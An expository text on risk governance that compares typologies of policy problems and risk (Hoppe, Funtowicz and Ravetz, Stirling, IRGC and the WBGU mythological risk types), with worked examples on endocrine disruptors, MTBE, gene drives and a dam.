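Thompson and Tuden match the way a decision is made to whether people agree about causes and about the outcomes they want. In a town that floods, if the engineers agree on how the river behaves and everyone wants dry houses, a specialist can compute the height of the embankment. If everyone wants dry houses but the engineers disagree about whether an embankment or dredging would work, they should pool their judgement and let the majority decide. If the engineers agree about the river, but farmers and townspeople each want the water sent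 to the other's land, representatives of both should bargain. When people disagree about both causes and outcomes, Thompson and Tuden leave the decision to inspiration, which no agency can write into its rules. It might come from a leader with a new idea that both sides will follow.

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas and Wildavsky ask how people decide which dangers to guard against when nobody can calculate the total risk they face. They classify problems by whether knowledge is certain or uncertain and whether consent is complete or contested. The solution is calculation when knowledge is certain and consent is complete, research when only knowledge is lacking, and discussion or coercion when only consent is lacking. They put a question mark in place of a solution when knowledge is uncertain and consent is contested. Listing coercion next to discussion is blunt but realistic, since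 even a fair vote forces the losers to live with something they rejected.

Agreement about causes is different from certain knowledge, so the two grids are not interchangeable, even though they look alike. Everyone involved can agree about a cause and be wrong, and one stubborn group can reject a finding that is all but certain.

### Structured and unstructured problems

Hoppe developed his own version with Matthijs Hisschemöller, another Dutch policy researcher. It crosses the certainty of the relevant knowledge with agreement on the norms and values at stake.

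In Hoppe's typology, a problem is structured when agreement on both facts and values is high. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which may have many pieces but only one correct arrangement. Officials and professionals can handle structured problems, such as paving roads and supplying clean water, by routine. A problem is unstructured when agreement on both is low, as it was on nuclear power in the Netherlands in the 1980s. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked" because any attempt to solve them starts a new dispute.

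In between are two kinds of moderately structured problem, which Hoppe labels by what people agree on:

- **Agreement on ends**: people want the same result but don't know how to get it. Hoppe's examples include obesity and traffic safety. The parties argue about what research to do, and bargain over who pays and who takes the blame if a measure fails.
- **Agreement on means**: people know what works but disagree about whether anyone should do it. When abortion reached the political agenda in the Netherlands, doctors already had a new and fully safe technique. The debate was therefore about whether abortion was permissible at all, and later about the conditions and about who had to be consulted.

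The remedy for an unstructured problem is problem structuring, in which people with rival views help work out what the problem is and what could be done about it. They consider both because a good definition has to fit a feasible solution. Politicians then choose one definition and give their reasons. Problem structuring fills the cell that Douglas and Wildavsky left open, but it does so by moving the problem out of that cell rather than by providing a way to decide within it.

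### Post-normal science

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, use a quarter circle instead of a table. The horizontal axis is systems uncertainty, meaning how poorly anyone understands the whole system at issue. The vertical axis is decision stakes, which include the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Curved lines divide the space into three bands:

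1. **Applied science**, nearest the corner, where uncertainty and stakes are both low and standard statistical routines are enough.
2. **Professional consultancy**, where practitioners such as doctors and engineers have to use personal judgement. Two competent safety engineers may model the same chemical plant differently.
3. **Post-normal science**, where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

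The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who called the routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions "normal science".

Each band requires a wider group than the last to check the quality of the work. Fellow specialists are enough for basic research, users join them for applied science, and clients join for consultancy. Post-normal science needs an "extended peer community" of everybody with a stake in the issue. Its members state their values, but they also examine the evidence and sometimes produce it. Local citizens, for instance, were the first to see a pattern in the vague symptoms of what is now called Lyme disease.

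Funtowicz and Ravetz answer the objection that laypeople lack theory and have their own interests by replying that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they don't notice. This is fair, but it doesn't help a regulator when a residents' survey contradicts a careful laboratory study.

Because the bands are curved, a high score on either axis puts an issue in the outer band. A well-understood risk that people fight over therefore gets the same treatment as a poorly understood one that nobody fights over, whereas Hoppe's grid separates the two. Funtowicz and Ravetz also use "decision stakes" sometimes for the size of what people could lose and sometimes for conflict between their purposes. These can differ. If a dam above a town is about to burst, people could lose a great deal, but everyone wants the same thing.

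Funtowicz and Ravetz do not expect an issue to stay in one band. People eventually agreed that the danger to health from lead in petrol was unacceptable, although the environmental and medical evidence was still inconclusive. Experts have raised and lowered their estimates of the danger from dioxin, and for such "yo-yo risks" Funtowicz and Ravetz would base policy on the uncertainty itself.

### Stirling's matrix

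The British researcher Andy Stirling asks separately whether there are problems with knowledge of the likelihoods and with knowledge of the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Likelihoods not known** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling's typology has no separate axis for values. They enter through the outcomes, because ambiguity arises when experts disagree over how to frame the options, contexts, benefits or harms. One expert may ask whether a product is safe and another whether it is worse than what people use now, and they can reach different answers from the same data. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for what Stirling calls uncertainty.

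*Keep it complex* (2010) recommends different methods for different cells. Probability calculations suit risk, as with airline-safety statistics. Under uncertainty, analysts can work through optimistic and pessimistic scenarios and state which decision rule favours which option. Under ignorance, they should ask how far people could reverse a commitment if it turned out badly, and whether pursuing several technologies at once would be wiser.

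One of his methods for ambiguity is multicriteria mapping, in which participants score the options on several criteria and then weight the criteria. Suppose, in an invented case, that a ban on a chemical scores 9 out of 10 for health and 3 for cost, while a warning label scores 5 and 8. If health has weight *w* and cost has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

ban = 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

label = 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

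The ban scores higher when *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A participant who gives health a weight of 0.7 prefers the ban by 7.2 to 5.9, and one who gives it 0.4 prefers the label by 6.8 to 5.4. An analyst who averaged their weights to 0.55 would report a near tie, which matches neither participant's view. The mapping instead shows both rankings and the weight at which they switch.

### Endocrine disruptors in the five schemes

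Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones. A well-known suspect is bisphenol A, which manufacturers have used in plastics and food-can linings. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to restrict such a chemical in food packaging. High doses harm laboratory animals, but toxicologists disagree about whether the much smaller amounts in food harm people, and about whether a slight change in hormone levels is a harm if no illness follows. Manufacturers and parents disagree about who should have to prove their case, and nobody has tested the chemical in most of the mixtures people swallow.

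| Scheme | Where the chemical falls | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Tuden | Disagreement about causes and outcomes | Hope for inspiration |
| Douglas and Wildavsky | Uncertain knowledge, contested consent | Unanswered |
| Hoppe | Unstructured | Have the rival parties help to define the problem |
| Funtowicz and Ravetz | Post-normal | Have those affected help to check the evidence |
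| Stirling | Uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, for different parts of the question | Obtain several findings, each with its assumptions |

The first three placements depend on how the regulator describes what people want. If the goal is healthy children, everybody shares it and only the causes are in dispute. Thompson and Tuden would then recommend a vote among experts, Douglas and Wildavsky would recommend research, and Hoppe would call the problem moderately structured. But if the regulator asks how much more people should pay for food to avoid a harm that may not exist, people no longer agree on what they want.

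Under all five schemes, it would be a mistake to ask one toxicologist for a safe dose and treat the answer as final, but they conflict beyond that. Suppose the regulator appoints nine toxicologists, who vote five to four that the amounts in food are harmless. If only the causes are in dispute, Thompson and Tuden would let the majority decide. Stirling would publish both positions with the reasons for each (perhaps the four give more weight to studies of newborn animals) and leave the choice to an accountable minister.

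Funtowicz and Ravetz would object that only toxicologists were on the panel. They point out that an average exposure can conceal damaging peaks and harm to susceptible groups. Workers who handle the chemical may know about peaks that would not show up in any food sample. On Hoppe's account, the vote may have come too early, because the panel might have answered the wrong question. Some parties may want to know whether food needs this packaging at all.

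Problem structuring takes time, and people keep eating the food while the parties define the problem. Funtowicz and Ravetz expect decisions to be urgent, and Stirling's questions about reversibility favour steps the regulator could later undo. The grids of Thompson and Tuden and of Douglas and Wildavsky do not provide for temporary measures. IRGC's scheme includes precaution for uncertain risks, but under Renn's rules a risk this ambiguous calls for public discussion instead.

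### Two differences from IRGC's scheme

That result arises because IRGC ranks its classes on a single scale, with ambiguity at the top, while the grids record knowledge and values separately. The Dutch abortion debate and the dispute over endocrine disruptors both involve strong disagreement about values, so IRGC's scheme classes both as ambiguity. Hoppe's grid puts them in different cells, so an agency using it can see that laboratory studies might help with the chemicals but not with abortion.

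IRGC's ladder has one advantage over Hoppe's typology because it distinguishes simple risks from complex ones. Hoppe points out that putting a man on the moon was a structured problem, however many departments and technologies it involved, so it falls in the same cell as paving a road. An agency planning its staff would find IRGC's distinction more useful.

*Uncertain Safety* (2009), a report by the Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), groups the IRGC's four classes into two pairs. Ordinary risk assessment remains suitable for simple and complex risks, while a new approach guided by precaution covers uncertain and ambiguous ones. This approach would let the regulator act on the chemical without first deciding whether uncertainty or ambiguity dominates. But it may rely too much on precaution, which would not have settled the dispute over the sea wall.

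Unlike IRGC, Stirling treats ignorance as a separate class. Klinke and Renn treat lack of knowledge as one component of uncertainty. But rules for decisions under uncertainty, such as maxmin, which chooses the option with the best worst case, need a list of possible outcomes, and under ignorance the outcome that matters may not be on the list. Stirling's example is the halogenated hydrocarbons, which seemed inert and harmless until scientists belatedly recognised that they were damaging the ozone layer. The early warnings came from dissenters and were not in the formal risk assessments.

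Risks are hard to sort into this class because a regulator who can name a danger is no longer wholly ignorant of it, while some ignorance surrounds every new technology. The class works better as a set of questions to ask in every case than as a separate category.

Stirling also doubts that scientific advice should end in one verdict. He wants it to be plural, presenting several reasonable interpretations, and conditional, tying each one to its assumptions and values. He supports this with a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, so a minister who read only one would not have known how widely the results varied.

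He also argues from logic, drawing on Nobel-winning work on rational choice, that analysis need not lead to a unique answer when people frame a problem differently. For example, three advisers of equal standing might disagree over whether to impose a ban, require a label or wait. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the label, then waiting, then the ban, and the third prefers waiting, then the ban, then the label. By two votes to one, the ban beats the label, the label beats waiting, and waiting beats the ban. A committee with these rankings that reports a single winner has therefore chosen it by some means other than counting its members' views.

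Officials may not want advice in this form. In a Unilever-funded study, Stirling and his colleagues mapped advisers' views on genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that the results would be "absolutely no use" in policy, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, liked them when she finally saw them. Stirling also cites as a precedent the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates and publishes its members' differing recommendations with their reasons. The committee shows that advisers can disagree in public without preventing a decision. It is a less helpful precedent for ambiguity, because the government sets the inflation target and members disagree mostly about how to reach that agreed goal.

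### How problems move from one cell to another

A more basic criticism, which Hoppe makes of his own typology, is that the cells do not describe problems at all. Hoppe and Turnbull argue in *The politicality of problem structuring* that problems are judgements people make about a situation, and that a problem stays structured only as long as a dominant group keeps defining it that way. The same set of issues can look unstructured now and structured later. If so, people give a problem its structure, partly through research and argument ("puzzling") and partly through political pressure ("powering").

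Hoppe expects policymakers to push problems towards the structured cell. They can hand a technical problem to experts, with fewer options to consider and less to explain to voters. If there is too much conflict for that, they will try to present the problem as moderately structured, and they may ignore information that complicates it without noticing. He derives this from general assumptions about busy politicians who have to account for their decisions. He also cites historical research on the European Union, which presented many of its rules as technical matters from the 1950s on, and on World Bank programmes in Indonesia. These cases make the tendency plausible, but they can't show how common it is.

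According to Hoppe, opponents can push the other way by denying the facts, calling the values one-sided, or rejecting the link between the two. In the food packaging example, a ministry might define the problem as keeping the chemical below a legal limit and give it to a technical committee. Campaigners could reply that the limit is based on the wrong studies, that it protects adults but not infants, or that a limit for one chemical is irrelevant when people are exposed to dozens. If many people accept any of these replies, the committee is working on a problem the public no longer recognises. Hoppe thinks long and bitter controversies begin this way.

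*Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (Hoppe, 2017) advises officials to treat every policy problem as unstructured at first and then work towards a structure. They should find out how the people affected describe the problem, try out rival descriptions, and break the problem into parts that somebody can solve. For car traffic, this gives six partial problems. Environmentalists want to reduce the demand for travel or spread it over time and space. Engineers want other modes of transport or new infrastructure, and supporters of the market want more roads or a charge for each mile driven. Several of these can be pursued together, so the parties can cooperate on some parts without agreeing on what the problem is. Hoppe recommends spending up to half of the time for analysis and design on finding the right problem, although that would be too much for a problem such as seat belts.

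The criticism is strongest against anyone who chooses a procedure solely by a problem's cell in a grid, because the parties may disagree about which cell it belongs in. That doesn't mean they can put the problem in any cell they like. The Dutch abortion debate took the form it did partly because doctors had a safe technique, which politicians could not have produced by redefining the issue. Making abortion safer also could not settle whether it was right.

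## Framing the risk and assessing public concerns

In pre-assessment, the participants in the IRGC process decide what the risk is and which rules to follow in studying it, much as Hoppe advises finding the right problem before solving it. Their choices shape both the technical assessment and the concern assessment that follow.

### Four tasks before the assessment

Pre-assessment consists of framing, early warning, screening and the choice of scientific conventions. The *White Paper on Risk Governance* doesn't put these in a fixed order, since a warning may come before anyone has framed a problem.

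Framing means choosing which events or effects to treat as a risk, and how to interpret them. In Renn's example of food safety, consumers may regard every artificial additive as a risk. Manufacturers may worry more about germs that grow because people store food badly, and environmental groups about industrial food as opposed to organic food. Regulators and bystanders such as the media also take part in framing. Renn thinks a common frame requires agreement on a goal and on whether the hazard affects it. The law often sets the goal, such as clean drinking water. For self-driving cars, IRGC suggests that pre-assessment could end with a map of the issues and each party's interests and views.

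Early warning is the search for new hazards. Observers look for unusual events, new activities, and gaps between what a model predicted and what happened. They also need someone who will act on what they find. The Pacific has had a tsunami warning system since 1965, but the Indian Ocean still had none in December 2004, when a tsunami killed about 230,000 people. According to IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), Indonesia has since built its own. In September 2007, the partly working system gave the authorities time to issue a warning 15 to 20 minutes before a wave arrived.

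In screening, officials decide how thoroughly to assess each risk, and by which route. They look at how much damage the hazard could do, how long it would last and how widely it would spread. A minor hazard may need only a short assessment, and in an emergency managers may have to act before any assessment. Renn adds that screening can help sort risks by complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. This saves effort, but if officials screen a risk as simple, they may skip the study of public concerns that would have shown it to be ambiguous.

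The last task is to settle the conventions that scientists will follow. Renn lists nine, including how to extrapolate from animals to people, whom to treat as exposed, and how to measure concerns. Another is the rule for combining different harms on one scale. Suppose a factory must choose between two solvents. Solvent A would cause 3 deaths and 10 chronic illnesses, and solvent B would cause 1 death and 100 chronic illnesses. If an illness counts as a fraction *w* of a death, the totals are:

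A = 3 + 10*w*

B = 1 + 100*w*

B looks safer if *w*, the weight of an illness relative to a death, is below 2/90, or about 0.022. A rule that counts only deaths favours B, while one that counts an illness as a twentieth of a death favours A, which scores 3.5 against B's 6. Scientists usually set such conventions, alone or with risk managers. Renn wants interested parties to know the conventions and understand the reasons for them, but not necessarily to help choose them.

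### A petrol additive and the frame of clean air

In the late 1970s, American refiners began to replace the lead in petrol with a chemical called MTBE. From 1992 they used more of it to meet new clean-air rules. Some environmental groups and regulators supported MTBE because it cut carbon monoxide and some other pollutants. Laboratory studies had already suggested that it breaks down slowly and moves easily through groundwater, but nobody assessed what would happen if it leaked from underground tanks around the country. In the mid-1990s it turned up in the drinking water of several communities, including Santa Monica in California.

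IRGC presents the MTBE case as one of inadequate factual knowledge, but it is also one of framing, because people had much of the relevant knowledge and treated MTBE as a question of air quality. People can detect MTBE in water at very low concentrations, and some supporters found this reassuring, since anyone would refuse to drink the water before it made them ill. That reasoning counts only illness as harm, whereas for water companies the bad taste was itself damage because it made large amounts of water unusable. Suppliers and users brought hundreds of lawsuits, although nobody established with certainty that MTBE had harmed anyone's health. A panel set up by the US Environmental Protection Agency later recommended that the agency study the effects of every major new additive on air, soil and water before its introduction.

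### Measuring what people fear and value

In a concern assessment, researchers ask how people perceive the danger, what they value, who they think gains and loses, and how likely they are to protest. A 2004 draft guide from the UK Treasury, which the white paper describes, lists six things to evaluate:

- how familiar people are with the hazard
- how well they understand it and its possible effects
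- whether the effects fall fairly on different groups and generations
- how much fear and dread they cause
- how much control people think they, or institutions, have over the risk
- how far they trust the organisations that manage it

The methods include surveys, focus groups, structured hearings with stakeholders, and economic models for effects such as lost income. A survey can show how common a view is. In one cited by IRGC, 65 per cent of the public, but few experts, judged the risk of nuclear power in their own country to be more than "very small". The figures do not explain this gap, but IRGC suggests that experts multiply probability by consequences, while most people also consider whether an accident could be catastrophic, and that some people distrust experts with ties to industry or government.

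A focus group could help separate these reasons, because a moderator can ask whether a safer reactor or a more independent regulator would change anyone's mind. A dozen volunteers can't show how common each reason is, so the researchers might then ask about them in a second survey. Hearings let unions, companies and campaign groups explain their positions in detail, but can miss people who belong to no organisation. IRGC wants qualified social scientists to do this work, since wrong information about perceptions can mislead a decision-maker as much as wrong information about the hazard.

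People surveyed for a concern assessment do not take part in the decision. At this stage, Renn would involve stakeholders directly only where their knowledge would improve the assessments.

### Joining the two assessments

The analysts combine the results in a risk profile, which sets out the estimates of harm and their margins of error, people's perceptions, the range of legitimate interpretations, and the social and economic effects. Decision-makers weigh these during evaluation, and the white paper gives no formula for combining them into one number.

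The two assessments produce evidence about different things. If most residents fear the smoke from an incinerator, their fear is good evidence that they will oppose it, but not that the smoke will make them ill. Renn accepts that facts and values influence each other but still wants to separate them, because a claim about what will happen needs a different justification from a claim about which outcome is better.

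Keeping the risk assessment separate from the concern assessment prevents double counting. Suppose a toxicologist estimates that a chemical will cause 2 cancers per million people, then raises the figure to 20 because residents are frightened. Managers would tighten the limit once because of the higher figure and again because the concern assessment reports the same fear. Readers also couldn't tell how much of the figure came from toxicology.

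American regulators tend to combine the summary of the evidence with the final judgement, while European regulators tend to separate them, especially for food. Renn sees good reasons for both approaches and doesn't insist on separate organisations for the two tasks. He would have assessors lead the judgement when a risk is complex but involves little uncertainty or ambiguity, and managers lead when major uncertainties remain and people draw very different conclusions from the results.

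IRGC cites the North Sea herring as an example of success. The fishery collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were low. When the signs returned in 1995, regulators quickly imposed quotas, drawing on a scientific assessment and a study of the concerns of fishermen and the industry. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC credits the combination of the assessment and the study, though prompt quotas might have saved the herring whatever the fishermen thought. The study of concerns may have helped mainly by making the short-term losses easier to accept.

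### Gene drives through both stages

In an appendix to the 2017 edition, IRGC applies its phases to gene drives, which scientists could use to spread a chosen gene through a wild population. In a sexually reproducing species, most genes have a 50 per cent chance of passing to each offspring, but a gene drive has a higher chance, ideally 100 per cent.

With a perfect drive, random mating and no harm to the carriers, the share of gene copies without the drive squares in every generation. If 1 per cent of copies carry the drive at the start, the share without it falls from 0.99 to 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. After nine generations it is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6 per cent. An ordinary gene that started at 1 per cent and neither helped nor harmed its carriers would still be at about 1 per cent. Real drives would be less efficient, but the calculation shows why a drive released in small numbers may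 still spread widely.

In pre-assessment, IRGC lists the possible benefits: eliminating malaria from entire regions, overcoming resistance to pesticides and herbicides, and removing invasive species. It wants scientists and regulators to work together early and to be clear about which rules would apply. It doesn't compare rival frames. For example, a health ministry might see a mosquito gene drive as malaria control and count the infections it prevents, while an ecologist might see it as the removal of a species and measure the effects on animals that eat mosquitoes. Both would also have to decide how far the study should extend, since mosquitoes cross borders.

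The risk assessment covers whether scientists can edit only the intended gene, whether they can reverse the change, and whether a gene drive could cause cascading damage in connected ecosystems. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of such damage, so IRGC suggests that assessors may have to work with scenarios.

For the concern assessment, IRGC says that society's perceptions and expectations matter, and that early engagement could prevent things from "spiralling out of control". It reports no survey or interviews. Researchers who applied the Treasury's six factors in a malarial district might find that people know the disease well but know very little about the technology. People across the border might also object that the mosquitoes will reach them without their consent.

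The missing data affect the classification. IRGC describes high uncertainty about how ecosystems would react, which is enough to call the risk uncertain, but the appendix has no evidence on whether the risk is also ambiguous. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025) reports that IRGC operated from 2003 to 2023 and has closed, so someone else will have to collect that evidence.

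### Failures at these stages

IRGC lists common failures in the 2017 edition, and its 2009 report gives examples of several:

- People miss or dismiss a warning. In 2000 Edward Gramlich of the US Federal Reserve warned its chairman, Alan Greenspan, about abusive subprime lending, years before the financial crisis.
- People act on a false alarm. US regulators sought to ban the sweetener saccharin because huge doses caused bladder tumours in rodents, but later research showed that those tests were not relevant to people.
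- Participants treat a widespread risk as a local one, or the reverse.
- Groups have conflicting frames, and may not even agree that the benefits are desirable.
- An extreme event comes as a surprise because no one knew of the hazard.
- Assessors pay too little attention to people's concerns, misunderstand their biases, or rely on weak data about them.
- Assessors or decision-makers leave out groups with a stake in the issue. They lose useful information, and the excluded groups have less reason to trust the result.

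A regulator who acts on weaker signals will miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms, so reducing one failure can increase the other unless the tests improve. Listing conflicting frames as a failure is odd, because pre-assessment is supposed to reveal them. The failure is presumably to overlook the conflict or to adopt one group's frame without discussion.

### Objections treated as perceptions

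Twenty years before IRGC existed, Wynne (1983), in *Public Perceptions of Risk*, criticised the division of risks into objective and perceived. He examined the transport of used nuclear fuel through British towns. Experts calculated the physical danger, and psychologists then explained why the public saw it differently: radiation is invisible, it reminds people of Hiroshima, and nobody chose to be exposed. Wynne objected that psychologists who reason this way take the experts' definition of the problem for granted, and so treat every other concern as a fact about the objector's mind. In 1980, Ipswich council tried to ban the shipments, and the government refused to give the ban legal force. A resident angry about this might have had an accurate idea of the accident rate but thought that the town should decide.

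Some of IRGC's later work is open to the same criticism. In 2009, IRGC put probabilities and damage under "factual knowledge" and the views of the public under "perceptions". On a page about cognitive biases in its 2017 chapter on concern assessment, IRGC attributes doubts about the safety of self-driving cars to a belief that humans drive better than machines, and advises industry and regulators to communicate more clearly. That would not help someone who is worried about who pays after a crash. MacGillivray and Pidgeon (2017) complain more generally that some risk governance practice has readily adopted a skewed picture of people as "cognitive misers", who save mental effort by using crude shortcuts. However, IRGC also tells assessors in the 2017 chapter to look for unfair distributions of benefits and risks, which are not biases.

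Renn replies in the white paper that society should supply the criteria for assessing risk and experts should supply the measurements. He rejects the view that only scientific concepts of risk are valid and that communication should correct everyone else, as well as the view that scientists should negotiate the facts with other groups as equals. Every group has the same right to raise a concern, and if people accept higher risks when they are in control, economists should not dismiss that preference as a mistake. But how far an activity harms what people care about should be judged mainly by those with the knowledge, skills or experience to measure it.

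This works well where a concern can be measured. If residents say that no district should bear more than its share of the shipments, analysts can count the shipments through each district. It works less well for an example Wynne takes from research in hospitals that handled radioactive materials. The staff showed almost no interest in the public controversy over low doses, but a plumber there might worry about whether he could trust the technicians to keep radioactive waste out of the ordinary drains. Whether they do is a question of fact, and the plumber may know more about it than an expert whose calculations assume that everyone follows the rules. Renn's mention of "experience" leaves room for such knowledge, but an agency could easily record the plumber's doubts as low trust and leave the calculations unchanged.

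Wynne (2005), writing about hydrogen energy, argues that policymakers should take account of the public from the start of policy design and that risk assessors should examine their own assumptions. Both can happen during the framework's pre-assessment stage if the people affected take part. But in its pre-assessment of gene drives, IRGC mentions only scientists and regulators. If no one else takes part, a villager who would prefer more bed nets would first be consulted when a researcher asked how she felt about gene drives. IRGC does ask about substitutes at the evaluation stage, but by then the assessors would have studied only the gene drive.

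## The six mythological risk types

IRGC's four classes describe what people know about a risk and what they agree on. The six older types from the German council WBGU are based on more features, including how far the damage would spread, how long it would last and how strongly people would object. *World in Transition*, WBGU's 1998 report, sorts 21 risks into these types and then assigns strategies to each type. Renn, then a council member, and Klinke, an associate researcher, were mainly responsible for the types.

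Klinke and Renn say the mythological names are more than decoration, because the myths date from a time when the Greeks were moving to organised farming and starting to see the future as something people make. The classification doesn't depend on this history, but the names make the types easier to remember.

### Nine criteria

Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, report that the council surveyed experts, including social scientists, and drew together the findings of studies on risk assessment and perception. It also looked at similar schemes in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland. It arrived at these criteria:

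1. **Extent of damage**: deaths, injuries, lost production and so on.
2. **Probability of occurrence**: how often the damage is likely to happen.
3. **Incertitude**: how uncertain the estimates are overall.
4. **Ubiquity**: how widely the damage would spread.
5. **Persistency**: how long it would last.
6. **Reversibility**: whether anyone could undo it, for example by replanting a forest.
7. **Delay effect**: how much time would pass between the cause and the damage.
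8. **Violation of equity**: how far the people who bear the risk differ from those who benefit.
9. **Potential for mobilisation**: how much conflict and distress the risk is likely to cause.

The 2006 list has nine entries, but Klinke and Renn later refer to "eight criteria". In 1999 they counted eight, with unfairness as one source of mobilisation. The 2006 list gives unfairness its own entry but also keeps it under mobilisation, so an analyst who added up the scores would count it twice. This has little effect on the classification, which depends on extreme scores on particular criteria rather than on a total.

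### Normal, intermediate and intolerable areas

The criteria first sort risks into three areas, which correspond to the green, amber and red of IRGC's traffic light. A normal risk has no extreme scores. Its probability is fairly well known, and the damage would be limited, local, short-lived and mostly reversible. Germany's federal government gives hydroelectric plants and household-waste dumps as examples in a report to parliament on the council's work (Bundesregierung, 2000).

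A risk belongs in the intermediate area if, for instance, it could do great damage or its probability is very uncertain. Dams and hazardous waste dumps are examples. (Many hydroelectric plants need a dam, so the same structure could fall in either area, depending on how the analyst describes it.) A risk is intolerable, as with nuclear winter, if it has these features and also offers little benefit, or if probability times damage is extreme. Governments should normally ban such risks, unless society agrees to run them for the opportunities they bring.

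The areas also affect how far a regulator can rely on the standard formula. Suppose one factory kills one worker every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year. In the normal area, Klinke and Renn accept this calculation and would weigh the result against the benefits. In the intermediate area, they consider risk aversion reasonable because the estimates are less reliable and a surprise could be very bad. A regulator who followed them could therefore be stricter with the second factory.

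### The profiles of the six types

Nine criteria allow a huge number of combinations, many of which have few or no real examples. The council kept six:

| Type | Probability | Damage | Distinctive feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Experts know both fairly well | Nuclear plants, large chemical plants, dams |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Experts can estimate only the damage | Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, floods |
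| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Experts suspect a danger but not its size | Sudden climate shifts, BSE ("mad cow disease") |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Effects are widespread, persistent and irreversible | Persistent pollutants such as DDT |
| Cassandra | High | High | The damage comes after a long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of species |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Many people fear or oppose it | Electromagnetic fields |

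Damocles dined beneath a sword that hung by a thread. A Cyclops had one eye, so he saw only one side of things. Pythia was the oracle at Delphi, whose warnings were always ambiguous. Pandora's box released evils that nobody could put back. Cassandra foretold the fall of Troy, but her fellow Trojans ignored her. The sight of Medusa turned people to stone.

Klinke and Renn put nuclear power plants under Damocles because engineers have studied how they fail. They put systems that warn of a nuclear attack under Cyclops because the chance of a disaster depends partly on how people behave. They cite a study from the Peace Research Institute in Frankfurt that found serious faults in the maintenance and operation of Russia's warning system.

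Climate change appears under three types. Gradual warming is a Cassandra risk because scientists can predict much of the damage but most of it will come later. Self-reinforcing warming or the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet is a Pythia risk because nobody can estimate the probability or full extent of either. The collapse of the Gulf Stream is a Cyclops risk because experts can estimate the damage but not the probability. The German federal government also cites a breakdown of ocean circulation as an example of an intolerable risk, so the same event seems to require both research and a ban.

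The council left out accidents that do limited damage each time, such as car accidents, even if they happen so often that the total number of victims is large. It also left out severe damage that is almost certain to happen, because it considered such risks plainly intolerable.

According to WBGU's *Categorization according to risk classes* (2000), a decision-maker sorts risks into these types only after placing them in the intermediate area. But two of the six types don't quite belong there. Klinke and Renn put Cassandra in the intolerable area because both its probability and its damage are high. In 1999 they put Medusa in the normal area, based on the best expert knowledge, although strong public opposition is one of the grounds for treating a risk as intermediate.

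### A dam in the decision tree

The sorting is one step in the council's decision tree. The definitions of the types give five questions for that step:

1. Can experts estimate the greatest possible damage? If they can, go to question 3.
2. If they can't, would the effects be widespread, persistent and irreversible? If so, the type is Pandora. If not, it is Pythia.
3. Is the possible damage high? If not, the type is Medusa when many people oppose the risk, and otherwise the risk belongs in the normal area.
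4. Can experts estimate the probability? If not, the type is Cyclops.
5. Is the probability high? If not, the type is Damocles. If it is, the type is Cassandra when the damage would come after a long delay. Without a delay, the risk is intolerable.

The old dam above a village, with its rival failure estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, shows how the questions work. Suppose the two engineers' flood models also give a worst case of between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths. The regulator has to choose the thresholds, and these are invented:

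| Question | Threshold | Answer | Effect of another threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can experts estimate the damage? | Estimates within a factor of 10 | Yes | If they must agree within 10 per cent, the answer is no, and question 2 applies |
| 2. Would it be widespread, persistent and irreversible? | All three | Not asked | If asked, the answer is no, because the flood is local, so the type is Pythia |
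| 3. Is the damage high? | 500 deaths | Yes | At 5,000 deaths it is no, so the type is Medusa if the villagers protest |
| 4. Can experts estimate the probability? | Estimates within a factor of 10 | No: the type is Cyclops | If a factor of 1,000 is enough, the answer is yes, and question 5 applies |
| 5. Is the probability high? | 1 in 100 a year | Not asked | If asked, the answer is no, so the type is Damocles |

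If the threshold in the last row were stricter, at 1 in 10,000, the dam would be intolerable by the first engineer's estimate but would still be classed as Damocles by the second's.

The regulator's first choice of thresholds makes this dam a Cyclops risk, although Klinke and Renn use dams as an example of Damocles. They presumably mean dams whose chance of failure engineers agree on. Their overview uses only "high", "low" and "uncertain", so a regulator has to supply the numerical thresholds.

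The threshold in question 3 is the most troubling. If "high" means 5,000 deaths, which is not absurd in a scheme for global risks, the protesting villagers count as people who fear something minor. Yet if the first engineer is right and a dam failure would kill 2,000 people, the expected toll is two deaths a year.

Research can also change a risk's type. Klinke and Renn describe an imaginary chemical that starts under Pandora because it is persistent and seems to cause irreversible harm. If someone can stop it from spreading, it moves to Pythia. If scientists can then estimate the damage and find that it is large, the chemical moves to Cyclops. It ends under Damocles if the probability turns out to be low, or moves towards Cassandra if the probability is high and the damage is delayed. If research confirms early on that the harm is irreversible, Klinke and Renn would replace the chemical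 or ban it. Because the type depends on what people know at the time, an agency has to revise it as they learn more.

### Disputes among experts

In the preface to *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn say that ambiguity management should deal with conflicts among experts and between experts and social groups. They assign discourse, their strategy for ambiguity, to Cassandra and Medusa, but say that neither type involves scientific uncertainty.

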